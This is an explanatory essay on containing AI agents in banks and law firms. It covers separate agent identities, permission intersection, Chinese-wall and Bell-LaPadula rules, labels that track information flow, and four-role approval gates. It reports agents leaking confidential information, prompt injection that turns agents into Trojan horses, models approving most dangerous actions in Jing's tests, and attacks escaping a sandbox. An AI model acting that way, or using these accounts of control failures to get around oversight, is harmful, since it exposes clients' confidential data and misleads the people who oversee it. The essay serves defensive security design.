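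NIST has nothing to sell, so its support counts for more than a vendor's, although it drew on public comments and discussions with the industry. None of this makes the advice wrong, but a vendor has more reason to explain how to give an agent access safely than to ask whether the agent should have it.

The comparison with employees is also loose. Microsoft advises organisations to build an agent's roles around tasks rather than teams or organisation charts. One of its sample roles is "Create a draft ticket", which is much narrower than a typical person's job. The closest human equivalent might be a temporary worker with brief access for a single task.

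Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model* (2026), a paper from the network company Cloudflare, starts from nearly the opposite premise. He argues that controls built for people fail quietly when organisations apply them to agents, "by granting too much, seeing too little, and trusting for too long". Yet he arrives at many of the same mechanisms, including separate identities and narrow permissions that expire. This agreement supports the mechanisms more strongly than the analogy with employees does.

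### A separate identity for each agent

Red Hat, an enterprise software company, calls it impersonation when an agent uses a person's login, as the coordinating agent might use the director's. Anyone who takes control of the agent can then do whatever that person can, and if the agent calls other agents, all their actions appear in the logs as that person's.

Red Hat recommends delegation instead, in which the agent keeps its own identity and receives limited permissions from the user. The access token that the agent shows to other systems records the user's name and its own. If the agent hands the work to a second agent, the new token includes the earlier names nested inside it. An investigator can later see that Alice asked the summarising agent, which asked the reviewing agent, which opened the file.

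AWS divides the identity further and attaches a different kind of limit to each part. Broad limits apply to the account that runs the agent's software, narrow limits apply to the individual call, and limits on what a particular user may see are passed along with that user's details. AWS also recommends an upper limit on the agent's permissions that holds even if someone rewrites its ordinary ones. This addresses Saltzer and Schroeder's worry about O'Hara, the user who might change the permissions on a file he could not open.

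Giving each agent a separate identity lets a bank cut off one agent's access, much as it would when dismissing an employee. If five agents share one password, the bank cannot stop a faulty one without stopping the other four. Microsoft wants teams to have a shutdown mechanism that invalidates an agent's credentials, and to practise using it.

### Working out what an agent may do for a user

Once the user and the agent have separate permissions, the bank needs a rule for combining them. Red Hat built a demonstration that uses the intersection of the two sets, which contains only what appears in both:

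effective permissions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

In the demonstration, Bob may read Finance and Admin documents. He delegates to a summarising agent that may read Finance and Engineering documents. Only Finance is in both sets, so the agent can read Finance documents and public documents for Bob.

| Document | Bob alone | Bob through the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering roadmap | No | No |
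| Quarterly financial report | Yes | Yes |
| Admin policies | Yes | No |
| HR guidelines | No | No |
| Company-wide summary (public) | Yes | Yes |

Bob can open three of the five documents himself but only two through the agent. Even an agent with access to every department could not get him the HR guidelines, because he lacks permission to see them. Separate policy software makes these decisions without the agents' involvement, so a clever prompt to an agent cannot widen access.

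The rule covers every agent in a chain. Suppose the summarising agent asks for a second opinion from a reviewing agent that may read Engineering and Admin. No department is open to Bob and both agents, so the reviewer can open only the public document for Bob, even though he and the reviewer both have access to Admin. This stops an agent from asking another agent to fetch a file that it may not open itself.

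The same rule narrows the other agents' access but puts the example bank's coordinating agent above the wall, unless the bank runs a separate coordinator on each side. When a banker asks the coordinating agent for a valuation, it passes the job to the advisory agent, which can open the client's file only if the coordinating agent's own permissions cover it. If the coordinating agent must also organise trades, it needs permissions on the trading side too.

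Red Hat's demonstration also rejects any request that isn't made on behalf of a user. That would be a problem for a bank, where much of the work runs overnight on a schedule.

### Credentials that expire with the task

Silverlock handles scheduled work by basing the agent's permissions partly on the task. Someone defines a template for the task once, listing the data and actions it requires. Each time the task runs, software limits the agent to what is allowed by all three of the template, the agent's own authority and the authority of whoever started the run, which may be a scheduler acting on a person's standing instructions. The agent can ask for less than this but never for more.

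His example is an agent that reconciles accounts each night. For ten minutes it may fetch one settlement report, read two ledgers, contact a supplier's support desk and post a summary in a fixed format to the finance team. The agent's credential expires by the time the task ends and is tied to a cryptographic key that is never exposed to the model, so a thief who copied only the credential could not use it.

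AWS suggests credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes. Microsoft suggests usually keeping an agent's identity stable and limiting how long it holds extra permissions, which makes the agent's history easier to follow. Either is better than a permanent key. NIST points out that such a key works for anyone who holds it, and that organisations often leave keys in configuration files and logs.

Expiry limits how long a stolen credential is useful, but it does little to limit what an agent reads while the credential is valid. Silverlock warns that an agent could send a database table outside the company before monitoring tuned to human speed reacts.

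### Different agents for preparing and validating a payment

Segregation of duties is perhaps the easiest control to extend to agents, because it depends more on which tools an agent has than on what it knows. The bank can give its payments agent a tool that creates transfers and give a second agent the only tool that approves them. BNY's digital employees that validate payments could fill the second role. Microsoft's separation of reading from writing works the same way, since an agent investigating a discrepancy cannot also change the record.

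The payment system has to enforce the division of duties itself. Microsoft advises that every downstream system check an agent's role on each call and not trust the agent that assigned the work. Otherwise the coordinating agent could report that the validator had approved a transfer, and the payment system would release the money without checking.

Microsoft also recommends software that analyses all of an agent's permissions together, to catch roles that are reasonable alone but risky in combination. These measures ensure that two agents take part in a payment, but they don't make the second agent's judgement independent of the first's.

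### Harvey's proposal for law firms

Pereyra's March 2026 essay is the most detailed attempt to apply ethical walls to agents. He begins by explaining why agents strain firms' existing walls.

An agent chooses which documents to read, whereas a lawyer using a chatbot mostly chooses what to show it. An agent asked to check the buyer's promises in a share purchase agreement might pull 50 documents from the firm's files. Some could come from a restricted matter because a document was misfiled or two companies have similar names. A lawyer who noticed the mistake would stop reading, but Pereyra thinks an agent would process whatever it had retrieved. In his view, the breach occurs when the agent opens a restricted document, even if no lawyer sees the result.

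Agents also carry context from one day to the next, which is much of their value on a deal that lasts for weeks. If an agent learns a fact on one client's matter and the firm then assigns it to a matter on the other side of an information barrier, the agent brings that fact along. A lawyer in that position is supposed to recognise the conflict and decline the work, but the agent will use everything it knows to produce the best document it can.

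His remaining concern is how many documents an agent can read. A junior associate may review 30 to 50 a day, and a supervisor has some chance of noticing one that shouldn't be there. An agent can read hundreds in minutes, and the supervisor sees only what it writes at the end.

Pereyra proposes making each client matter a hard security boundary. Law firms already file documents and bill hours by matter number. Each agent, conversation and draft would also belong to one matter, and an agent could not access anything outside it. The agent would therefore have narrower access than its supervising lawyer, who may work on twenty matters.

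The walls would come from the firm's existing systems. When the conflict database records a wall between two matters, the AI platform would enforce it on what an agent retrieves, keeps in its context and produces. A firm whose walls exist only in spreadsheets and emails would first have to put them into a form that software can read.

If the system could not confirm that a document belonged to the matter, the agent would have to skip it and flag the uncertainty. Pereyra says document systems often allow access in doubtful cases instead and log it for later review. That may be tolerable when the user is a person who will notice the wrong client's name on the first page. Pereyra accepts that skipping doubtful documents will sometimes make the agent's work less complete.

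Refusal helps only when the system detects uncertainty. If someone files a restricted document under the wrong matter, its label is clear but false, so the agent would open it. Pereyra lists misfiling among the dangers, and his boundary is vulnerable to it because the boundary depends on the filing system.

The last part of the design is a log that could satisfy a court. When an opponent tries to disqualify a firm, the firm has to show whom it screened, when, and how. Pereyra wants the firm to be able to show the same for the AI, with a record of every retrieval, context window and session. Such a record goes further than the sworn assurances that Lord Millett distrusted. A wall built into the platform is also closer to the established structure he preferred than one assembled for a single case.

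The design suits litigation, where a lawyer rarely needs one client's papers to serve another. It fits less well with work that draws on many matters, such as finding the best clause the firm has ever negotiated, and a document vault shared by several teams would need its own walls. The essay ends with an advertisement for Harvey's implementation and reports no test of how well it works.

### How far practice has got

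Most organisations have not done what these guides recommend. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. About 70% let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Although 84% claimed they could see how AI reached their data and systems, only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took. About half would have trouble proving that a wall had held by the standard Pereyra sets for law firms.

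Respondents mostly agreed that limiting what AI can reach matters more than trying to predict every threat. But when the survey asked for their two main controls, explicitly defining what an agent may do came last, with about a quarter choosing it. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, which sells software for restricting connections between systems, told Zorz that organisations plan to tighten an agent's permissions once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". His company gains from tighter permissions, but his explanation is believable. Microsoft describes the same problem, in which a team gives an agent read access, later wants it to fix what it finds, and grants broader access than it intended.

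A firm's agents may not inherit the information barriers it has built for its staff. *Control 1.22* (2026), part of a guide for financial firms that use Microsoft's software, sets out which agents do. An agent that one person uses in a private chat inherits that person's barrier and can retrieve only what that person could. An agent in a shared Teams channel doesn't inherit barriers consistently, and one on a public website has no barrier to inherit. The guide advises firms to keep agents out of any channel shared by departments that a barrier is meant to separate. It also recommends a simple test in which someone in research asks an agent for a marked document planted on the trading side.

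Such barriers also depend on administrative data. The software sorts staff into segments using details such as their department, and the barriers do not apply to anyone without a segment. Presumably they would not apply to an agent working for such a person either.

Financial regulators have mostly extended their existing rules to agents. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, written by Ruppert and published by FINRA in January 2026, created no new requirements. But Ruppert observed that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may lack the transparency and predictability that ordinary supervision assumes. He listed agents that execute trades among the types that firms were beginning to explore.

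FINRA's next annual report, in December 2026, was more cautious. According to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, FINRA's suggestions include giving agents narrow access, keeping detailed logs, establishing clear authority to shut an agent down, and keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems. A quarter of member firms told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

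The suggestion about trading and payments does not fit the employee model, since a bank would be unlikely to hire a trader and forbid her to trade. If the example bank followed it, the trading agent could recommend orders and the payments agent could draft transfers, but people would have to carry them out. FINRA seems to think that existing duties apply to agents, but that agents should not do some existing jobs for now.

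In July, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, published a white paper on a framework for AI agents that it had worked on with the financial industry (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*, 2026). According to Family Wealth Report, the paper proposes checkpoints that verify and record an agent's intended action before the agent carries it out. This resembles a four-eyes rule, except that software can do the checking. In May, the US cybersecurity agency and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance on adopting agents. Their announcement warns of agents gaining more privileges than intended and of gaps in accountability (CISA, 2026).

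Technical standards are less advanced. NIST's project on agent identity is still soliciting comments, according to its NCCoE page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The project's scope is also narrow. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues excludes agents from untrusted outside sources and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and answers from them, although a leak across an information barrier could easily start there.

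### What a role does not control

The main objection is that a role determines which documents an agent opens, but not what the agent concludes from them or whom it tells. Silverlock, who supports narrow permissions, gives an example. An agent serves a team that includes Alice, who is allowed to see revenue figures, and Bob, who is not. The agent summarises a discussion using a source that only Alice can read, and then Bob asks it a question. Every access was legitimate, yet an honest answer could give Bob the figures. If the agent stores an answer it prepared for Alice and reuses it for Bob, it can leak the figures without opening any document.

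Permission intersection doesn't solve this. It can stop the agent from opening Alice's source on Bob's behalf, but the contents are already in the agent's context from the earlier request. The bank's takeover plan leaked the same way, when an agent that had broken no access rule sent a message about heavy trading volume.

A defender of the employee model can reply that a banker's role never controlled what she said at lunch either. Institutions managed that risk by separating people with information barriers, recording who crossed them, and monitoring trades. They can separate agents more thoroughly than they can separate people. An agent confined to one matter has nothing to reveal from another, and the bank can start a new agent for the next client at little cost. Pereyra also wants walls enforced on both what an agent reads and what it outputs.

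This is a good reply for the advisory and trading agents, which have little reason to share anything. It is much weaker for the coordinating agent, whose job is to combine what the others report, and for any assistant that serves a mixed team. Silverlock sees two ways to make such an agent safe with existing tools. The organisation can run a separate copy for each person, or it can limit the shared agent to what everyone present may see. Both lose much of the benefit of sharing an agent, and he says Cloudflare is "not comfortable" claiming that anyone can yet build a complete solution. He suggests working towards a form of information-flow control in which each item's label records the authority under which the agent obtained it.

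## The view that data flows must be controlled outside the model

Supporters of information-flow control think a bank should add software that tracks what each agent has read and blocks any message that could carry that information where it isn't allowed. The bank can also instruct the agent to respect the barrier, but the barrier should hold even when the agent ignores those instructions.

### Why an instruction is not enforcement

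Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives designers the rule of thumb that anything an agent can do at a user's request, it can also do because the model made a mistake or an attacker planted text for it to read. If the coordinating agent can tell the trading agent about a client's plans, the bank should expect it to do so eventually.

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested how well models follow an instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra all received this instruction, and each ruled on 150 proposed actions five times. Together the models permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous actions and 94.7% of the disguised ones.

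These percentages overstate the disobedience because Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an unsupervised agent might grant its own request. But a model that stopped to ask was following its instructions, and GPT-6 Astra asked in about a third of all its answers. The models' inconsistency is harder to dismiss. Even at the setting that should minimise randomness, they gave the same answer all five times in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model, so a compliance officer could not tell a regulator how such a control would behave.

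A deterministic check always gives the same answer for the same action and policy, so the bank can test it in advance and an auditor can read the rule behind it. It is also cheap. Jing's check used no model, while the three models cost an average of $0.22 per decision. Its weakness is that it can apply only the rules people have managed to write down, and they have been working on rules for confidential information since the 1970s.

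### No read up, no write down

David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the research organisation MITRE, worked out for the US Air Force what a computer must check if it holds files at several levels of classification. Their model has two main rules. If L(S) is the level of a running program S, and L(O) is the level of a file O, then:

S may read O only if L(S) ≥ L(O)

S may write to O only if L(O) ≥ L(S)

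The "no read up" rule limits what programs can read, as a clearance does for people. The "no write down" rule is less intuitive because it stops a program running at the secret level from writing to an unclassified file, even if the text is harmless.

Bell (1974) explained in *Secure Computer Systems* that a program that can read a secret file while writing to a file with a lower classification might copy the secret across. The system would still list the second file under its lower classification, and so would apply the wrong rule to it. Bell exempted trusted programs, but only after someone had demonstrated that they would not mix levels in this way. Nobody can yet demonstrate this for a language model that reads text from strangers.

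The write rule is aimed not at people but at Trojan horses, programs that misuse a person's access without the person knowing. Sandhu (1992) pointed out in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* that someone with a top-secret clearance may still write an unclassified memo, because the organisation trusts that person to leave the secrets out. An agent that follows a prompt injection is much like a Trojan horse, so a rule that would be far too strict for office staff suits agents rather well.

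### Brewer and Nash's rules for competing clients

A bank's main problem is keeping bankers who have worked on one client's files away from a competitor's. Levels of secrecy don't capture this restriction, because two oil companies' files may be equally confidential, and a banker may work on either one if she has not worked on the other. Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989) turned this practice into rules that a computer can enforce.

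They grouped files by company, and grouped competing companies into *conflict of interest classes*. The system records every file that each user opens. When a user asks to read a new file, the system compares it with everything on that record:

for every file already opened, either its conflict class ≠ the new file's class, or its company = the new file's company

A user who has opened nothing may therefore start with any company. After that, the user can read more about the same company or about companies in other classes, but never about a competitor.

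The write rule lets a user write to a company's files only if the read rule allows access to them and the user cannot read raw data about any other company. Raw data is data that has not been *sanitised*, meaning disguised so that readers cannot tell which company it describes.

Suppose the example bank has four clients, Bank A, Bank B, Oil Company A and Oil Company B. The two banks form one conflict class and the two oil companies form another. A new advisory agent makes these requests in order:

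| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read Oil Company A's file | Allow | The agent has read nothing yet |
| Write to Oil Company A's file | Allow | The agent has read no other client's data |
| Read Bank A's file | Allow | Bank A is in a different conflict class |
| Read Oil Company B's file | Refuse | The agent has read a competitor's file |
| Read Bank B's file | Refuse | The agent has read a competitor's file |
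| Write to Oil Company A's file | Refuse | The agent could copy in Bank A's data |
| Write to Bank A's file | Refuse | The agent could copy in Oil Company A's data |

Once the agent has read raw data from two clients, the write rule bars it from writing to either client's files, even though the clients don't compete. This prevents leaks through other agents. Suppose one agent advises Bank A and Oil Company A, and a second advises Bank A and Oil Company B. If the first agent copied Oil Company A's data into Bank A's file, the second could read it there and would then know secrets from both oil companies, though neither agent would have broken the read rule. Brewer and Nash proved that, under the write rule, raw data can never leave its own company's files, while sanitised data can go anywhere.

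They also worked out how many people such a system needs. If the largest conflict class contains five car makers, the firm needs at least five analysts to cover them all. It may need more, because the analysts choose their own assignments. If all five also choose Oil Company A, none of them may read about Oil Company B. A 1980s finance house would have had to pay extra salaries to fill such gaps, a cost that a bank using copies of one agent mostly avoids.

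The model depends on firms sanitising data well enough to prevent anyone from working out its source. Brewer and Nash assumed that firms can do this and left the problem of inference aside. Their system also tracks only what a user has read on the computer, so it would let an analyst who had heard about Oil Company A in conversation open Oil Company B's file.

### Sandhu's answer, which restricts sessions

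Sandhu thought the write rule made the model useless in practice. A consultant could work normally for one client, but after joining a second project could no longer save anything. Even with a single client, the consultant could not write to a public bulletin board. He called these consequences "clearly unacceptable" for any system that was more than a read-only store of confidential information.

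He traced the problem to Brewer and Nash treating people and programs as the same thing. The read rule should follow the person, because a consultant who has read about Bank A will remember it tomorrow. The write rule is meant to stop Trojan horses, so it only needs to restrict the programs running in a particular session.

In Sandhu's version, each consultant has a label with one slot for each conflict class. Jane's label starts with its bank and oil company slots empty. After she reads about Bank A and Oil Company A, her label is [Bank A, Oil Company A], and it can never lose an entry. When she logs in, she chooses a session label containing some or all of those entries. A session labelled [Bank A, –] can read public files and Bank A's files, and write to Bank A's. To work for the oil company, Jane starts another session. She can serve both clients in one day, but a program running in a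 single-client session cannot carry data from one client to the other.

If she needs to compare the two clients, she can open a session with the full label. Anything she writes there goes into a file labeled with both names, which someone cleared only for Bank A cannot open. A combination of Bank A and Bank B would get a top label that the system never gives to a session, so nobody could read the result.

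This scheme also answered Brewer and Nash's claim that Bell and LaPadula's model could not represent their policy because it keeps no record of what a person has already read. If a manager wants to reassign a sick analyst's files to a colleague, for example, the system must check whether that colleague has seen a competitor's files. Sandhu put this history into the person's label, which let Bell and LaPadula's two rules work unchanged.

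Sessions suit AI agents better than they suited Jane. After finishing with Bank A, she could open a session for the oil company and type in what she remembered, but Sandhu trusted her not to. An agent that starts with an empty context has nothing to carry over, unless it has a lasting memory, a shared search log or a model trained on client files. Sandhu wrote in a footnote that a user who has already seen company information elsewhere should start with a label that reflects it. By the same reasoning, an agent that loads yesterday's notes should also load their labels.

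The bank still needs a permanent reading history for each person, even if each new copy of the advisory agent starts with no memory of other clients' files. If every new copy could read any client's file, a banker could learn about two competitors by using two freshly started agents. Brewer and Nash warned against attaching their read rule to a combination of user and program for the same reason, because a user could then read about both competitors by using two programs. The coordinating agent also needs a permanent reading history if it keeps what the other agents send it.

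### How labels work in an AI agent

Modern information-flow control for agents applies the same ideas to every item an agent reads, and the software does most of this processing between tool calls. Microsoft divides the process into labelling, propagation and a check before each action.

Each tool result reaches the agent with two labels. A *confidentiality label* records who may read the content, perhaps as a list of names. An *integrity label* records whether it came from a trusted source. A client's valuation might be trusted and readable only by the mergers team, while a supplier's invoice would be untrusted regardless of who may read it.

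Anything the agent then produces inherits the restrictions of everything that could have influenced it. If one of the inputs was untrusted, the output is untrusted. Only people who could read all of the inputs may read the output. Microsoft gives the example of an assistant handling Alex's inbox. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco, who isn't supposed to know the figures yet, has written to Alex as well. After the assistant has read both messages, the permitted readers of any reply are:

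{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Before the assistant sends a reply to Marco, a *policy engine*, software that applies written rules, checks whether he is on this list. He is not, so the assistant cannot send the message by itself. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, his name would have been in both sets and the reply could have gone out.

The software treats the reply as if it might mention the sales figures, so it never has to check. Labels could therefore have caught the coordinating agent's tip about heavy volume, which a filter searching for the client's name would have missed. Labels attached only to passages of text can disappear when a model paraphrases the passages, which is a reason to label the agent's whole context as well.

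Integrity labels protect the bank in the other direction. They let software stop the payments agent from releasing money while it is reading a supplier's invoice. A policy can also combine both kinds of label. Microsoft describes one that stops a coding agent from posting publicly once its context holds both untrusted text and private code. If the context holds only one of the two, the agent can continue on its own.

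### Who may authorise a release

A bank could not operate if labels could never be removed. The takeover plan is eventually announced in a press release, and before that an analyst may need to see part of it. Computer scientists call an authorised removal of restrictions *declassification*. Bell's exemption for trusted programs served the same purpose, and so does the control room's procedure for bringing an analyst over the wall.

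One of Microsoft's sample policies lets a message go to a chat channel if every member is already allowed to read its content. Otherwise, the software asks a person to decide and lists the members who would gain access. This avoids constant approvals, which Microsoft argues scale poorly and make people less vigilant.

The sample policy also lets a message through, no matter who is in the channel, if nothing untrusted has entered the agent's context. This exception makes sense as a defence against prompt injection, because an outsider cannot trigger the release. But it would not have protected the takeover plan, because the coordinating agent had read only the bank's own trusted reports when it made its mistake. A bank using such a policy for an information barrier would have to remove the exception and leave releases to the control room.

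The labels also have to be correct when they are assigned. In the version that Microsoft built with the code-hosting service GitHub, files from private repositories are labeled "private" and "trusted", and files from public ones are labeled "public" and "untrusted". A misfiled document would therefore get the wrong label, so labels are as vulnerable to misfiling as Pereyra's client matters are. A bank would need much finer distinctions, since everything on both sides of its barrier is private. Someone would also have to write rules for how labels pass through each tool the agents use and when an agent may call it.

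### FIDES and CaMeL

Microsoft's research design, FIDES, is now available in experimental form in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent. The experimental version keeps one label for the agent's entire context, updates the label after every tool result and attaches it to every later call. It enforces policies for selected GitHub tools but does not yet cover other services. Microsoft has also added information-flow control to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents.

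The Agent Framework version can put untrusted content into a *variable*, which the main model can pass to a tool without reading the content. If the main model needs a fact from the content, it can have a separate *quarantined model* read the content and answer. The main model can also open the variable itself, but its context then takes on the untrusted label.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL relies more heavily on this separation. A privileged model receives the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a short program to carry out the request. A quarantined model without tools reads any untrusted text the program needs. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the bank's policies before calling a tool.

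Suppose a manager asks such a system to pay a supplier's latest invoice. The privileged model writes a program that finds the invoice, asks the quarantined model for the amount, looks up the supplier's account in the bank's records and prepares the transfer. Text hidden in the invoice cannot add another payment, because the program was complete before any model read the invoice. A policy can also require the account number to come from the bank's records. The invoice could still state a false amount, so someone has to check it against the order.

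CaMeL's developers reported in 2025 that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test environment for agents facing prompt injection, compared with 84% for the same kind of system without the defence. That drop is modest for a system that offers a guarantee, though the guarantee covers only what the policies forbid. Task Shield is less strict and checks whether each tool call serves the user's goal. Jing cites its AgentDojo results, in which 2.07% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 69.79% of tasks. The two systems used different models, so their completion rates can't be compared fairly. Microsoft's post describes working prototypes of FIDES but gives no completion rates for them.

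CaMeL suits tasks whose steps a model can plan in advance. It works less well for a request such as "do what the client asks in this email", where the plan depends on the email's untrusted text.

### When everything becomes restricted

Inherited labels only get stricter. Each report the coordinating agent reads can remove more permitted readers, until almost nobody may receive what it writes, even a message about office hours. Practitioners call this *label creep*. Sandhu found the same problem in Brewer and Nash's write rule.

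The simplest solution is to start a new session. The bank could give the coordinating agent one session for the merger and another for routine notices. Microsoft suggests alternatives for tasks that must stay in one session. Storing restricted content in variables keeps it out of the model's context. Labels on individual fields let an agent read that a report is finished without reading the valuation. An agent that knows the labels and policies can take them into account when it plans, for instance by sending the public messages before it opens the confidential file.

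A quarantined model can also reduce a long document to a very short answer. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Amazon's software of the same name for running agents, gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports, which anyone can write. A small program gives each report to a temporary agent that has no access to files or the network. The program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" in reply, and treats any other output as "unclear". A malicious report can take over the temporary agent, and the answer may be wrong, but the report can influence the main agent only through the choice among three words, which carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information.

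Eisenach and colleagues apply similar reasoning to secrets leaving an organisation. One agent can read a private project but has no network access. Another can search the web but cannot see the project. They communicate only by mail, so the private agent might ask for recent papers on some method and receive a summary. Let S be the private material, M everything the private agent sends, E everything the researcher sends to the outside world, and Z the public information both start with. If M is always exactly k bytes long, then:

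I(S; E | Z) ≤ I(S; M | Z) ≤ H(M | Z) ≤ 8k bits

I measures how much one thing reveals about another, and H measures how much information a message can contain. The researcher cannot reveal more about the project than it learned from the mail, however many searches it runs, and k bytes hold at most 8k bits. The result holds only if the agents have no other way to communicate and the timing and number of messages reveal nothing. L3M does not yet limit the amount of information sent.

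Even with this limit, an answer could reveal the example bank's takeover target, because twelve bits are enough to identify one company in a list of 4,096. The limit will keep a whole client file from leaking, but a single word can be enough to trade on. Short answers are therefore a better defence against planted instructions, which need more space, than against leaks of small, valuable facts.

### Planning, approving, executing and auditing

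Labels restrict where information may go. They do not by themselves prevent one agent from planning and approving its own payment. Jing built a system that divides an agent's power to act among four roles:

- A planner proposes an action.
- A policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person, and treats silence as a refusal.
- An executor carries out approved actions after checking the approval again.
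- An auditor reviews the log on a schedule.

The design is inspired by imperial China, where separate departments drafted, reviewed and carried out policy. The agent has no write access to the gate or the log. The gate follows fixed rules, so the planner cannot change the gate's decisions by arguing.

An approval in this system covers only the exact bytes that will run. The gate computes a digital fingerprint of the file it approves, and the gate and executor both recompute it before the file runs. If one character has changed, the approval is void. Each approval also works only once. In the example bank, permission to pay a supplier £10,000 would not cover a payment of £10,001, the same amount to a different account, or the same payment again tomorrow.

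Jing added both features after tests exposed the need for them. Early on, an approval covered only the description of an action, so the file could change afterwards. With the executor's check of the file, the system blocked 90.3% of attacks on approvals, up from 61.3% without it. An early version also let an agent use an approval twice, which reviewers of the design did not notice. They missed all four of the implementation defects that the tests revealed, including one that made the system look stricter because part of it had stopped working.

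Jing's full test set contained 313 cases. The main results come from 117 disguised attacks that were capable of running:

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% |
| Gate checking each command | 43.6% |
| All four roles, with approvals | 30.8% |
| All four roles inside a sandbox | 7.7% |

Much of the final improvement came from the sandbox, a restricted area of the computer enforced by the operating system. The basic gate stopped 64 attacks, the rest of the four-role system stopped another 15, and the sandbox stopped 27 of the remaining 36. Jing warns against attributing the sandbox's effect to the division of roles. A bank that adopted the four roles without the sandbox would be exposed to about four times as many of these attacks.

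The 7.7% also needs some care, because Jing calculated it from a model of how the sandbox should behave. When Jing ran a subset of the attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 with usable results succeeded, or 7.6%. The agreement is partly luck, because the model also predicted five successes, but five different attacks succeeded. One of them got outside the sandbox's boundary. A direct comparison gives firmer evidence that the sandbox matters. Of 88 attacks, 45 more ran with the sandbox off than with it on, and none ran only when it was on.

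The protected system also refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1%. The gate had approved all six, but the sandbox blocked them because its boundary was narrower than the gate's. Jing recommends making the two boundaries match, which might recover much of the lost work without weakening the gate. If an agent at a bank failed on legitimate tasks at that rate, staff would soon ask for a way around the controls.

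When two programs wrote to the auditor's log at once, about 10% of the records were lost, and with eight programs the loss rose to 31%. Locking the file during each write eliminated the losses but made writing about four and a half times slower. A bank with many agents would need to test how its logging handles simultaneous writes before relying on the logs in court.

Jing tested one kind of computer and left out agents that work together to defeat the controls. The gate also checks an action without considering what the agent knows. It could stop the payments agent from changing a transfer after approval, but it would let the coordinating agent send an ordinary-looking message based on the takeover plan. The bank would need labels to stop that message.

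### Separating the agent that builds from the agent that runs

L3M combines limits on knowledge with limits on action. Eisenach and colleagues follow the principle that nobody who can write an action may also authorise it, and no process that can read private data may also send it out. Their main example concerns software, where a computer will execute the text an agent writes.

A *builder* agent first downloads the outside components it needs. It has network access but sees only public lists of components, not the company's source code. It then gets access to the source code and loses network access for that stage and all later ones. If a component turns out to be missing, the plan has failed and someone must correct it.

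The builder may not run the finished program. A separate *runner* agent does that, and it cannot change the program or its source and can write only to a new, empty output folder. The parent agent that supervises both identifies the program to the runner by a fingerprint of its exact contents. If a planted instruction takes over the builder, the builder can produce bad code, but the parent must still hand that code off before it runs. A compromised runner cannot alter the program and has no network access. Building software can itself execute code, however, so the builder needs a sandbox too.

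L3M prevents any agent from increasing its own permissions or giving a new agent more permissions than it has, and L3M's developers have proved this about the code that performs the check. The split between builder and runner, however, is optional. The software allows a manager to give one agent both the private source and unlimited network access, which removes the protection that the split provides.

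Eisenach and colleagues measured how much restrictions reduced performance by running Claude Opus 5 on 37 computing tasks, with three attempts at each. It solved 27.0% of them with only tools whose effects L3M could undo or limit in advance, and 41.7% when they added a general command line without review. Anthropic's Claude Code, with its permission checks turned off, solved 59.5%. The developers had not yet tuned L3M, so its gap with Claude Code reflects more than the restrictions. The two L3M results are a cleaner comparison, and the restricted agent's success rate was about two-thirds of that of the agent with the command line.

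These tests measured the restricted tools, not the split between builder and runner. Neither they nor Jing's experiment involved two competing clients, so they give little idea of how much a working information barrier would hinder a bank. In a computing task, a blocked command usually produces an error that the agent can see and try to work around. But if a label stops the coordinating agent from sending a useful and harmless message, the trading agent will carry on without it, and the bank may never learn how the message would have helped.

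## The view that agents need context and judgement more than walls

An agent that knows too little can also do damage. Suppose the example bank's trading agent, properly cut off from the takeover plan, buys a large stake in the target company because of public news, a week before the takeover is announced. The purchase is innocent, but it looks like insider dealing, and the bank has to show that it wasn't. An agent that knew about the plan and kept it confidential could have avoided the purchase.

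People who hold this view think organisations should give agents more context and train them to judge what they may pass on. They think separation itself causes harm, because an agent that sees only its own part of the work may act badly or fail to recognise which rule applies.

### What a divided group fails to work out

Psychologists study one drawback of separation with a puzzle called a hidden profile, in which a group has to choose between options. The facts that everyone has favour a wrong answer, and members can find the right one only by pooling the facts that each of them holds alone.

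*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) turned the puzzle into 65 tasks for groups of AI agents. Across 15 models, the groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The agents were free to talk to each other, but they settled early on the evidence they had in common and didn't ask what the others might know. According to *Consilience* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, a larger model or a better reasoner did not reliably help.

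Some of this loss is recoverable, since Li and colleagues got much better results by giving the agents a structured way to communicate. But an information barrier blocks some of the exchanges that this structure would encourage. At the example bank, that would mostly affect the coordinating agent.

### What the law asked of the FBI

The best-known human example is the wall between intelligence and criminal investigators at the FBI. *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing* (Grewe, 2004), a staff monograph for the 9/11 Commission, traces how a fairly narrow legal limit on sharing information grew into a near-ban.

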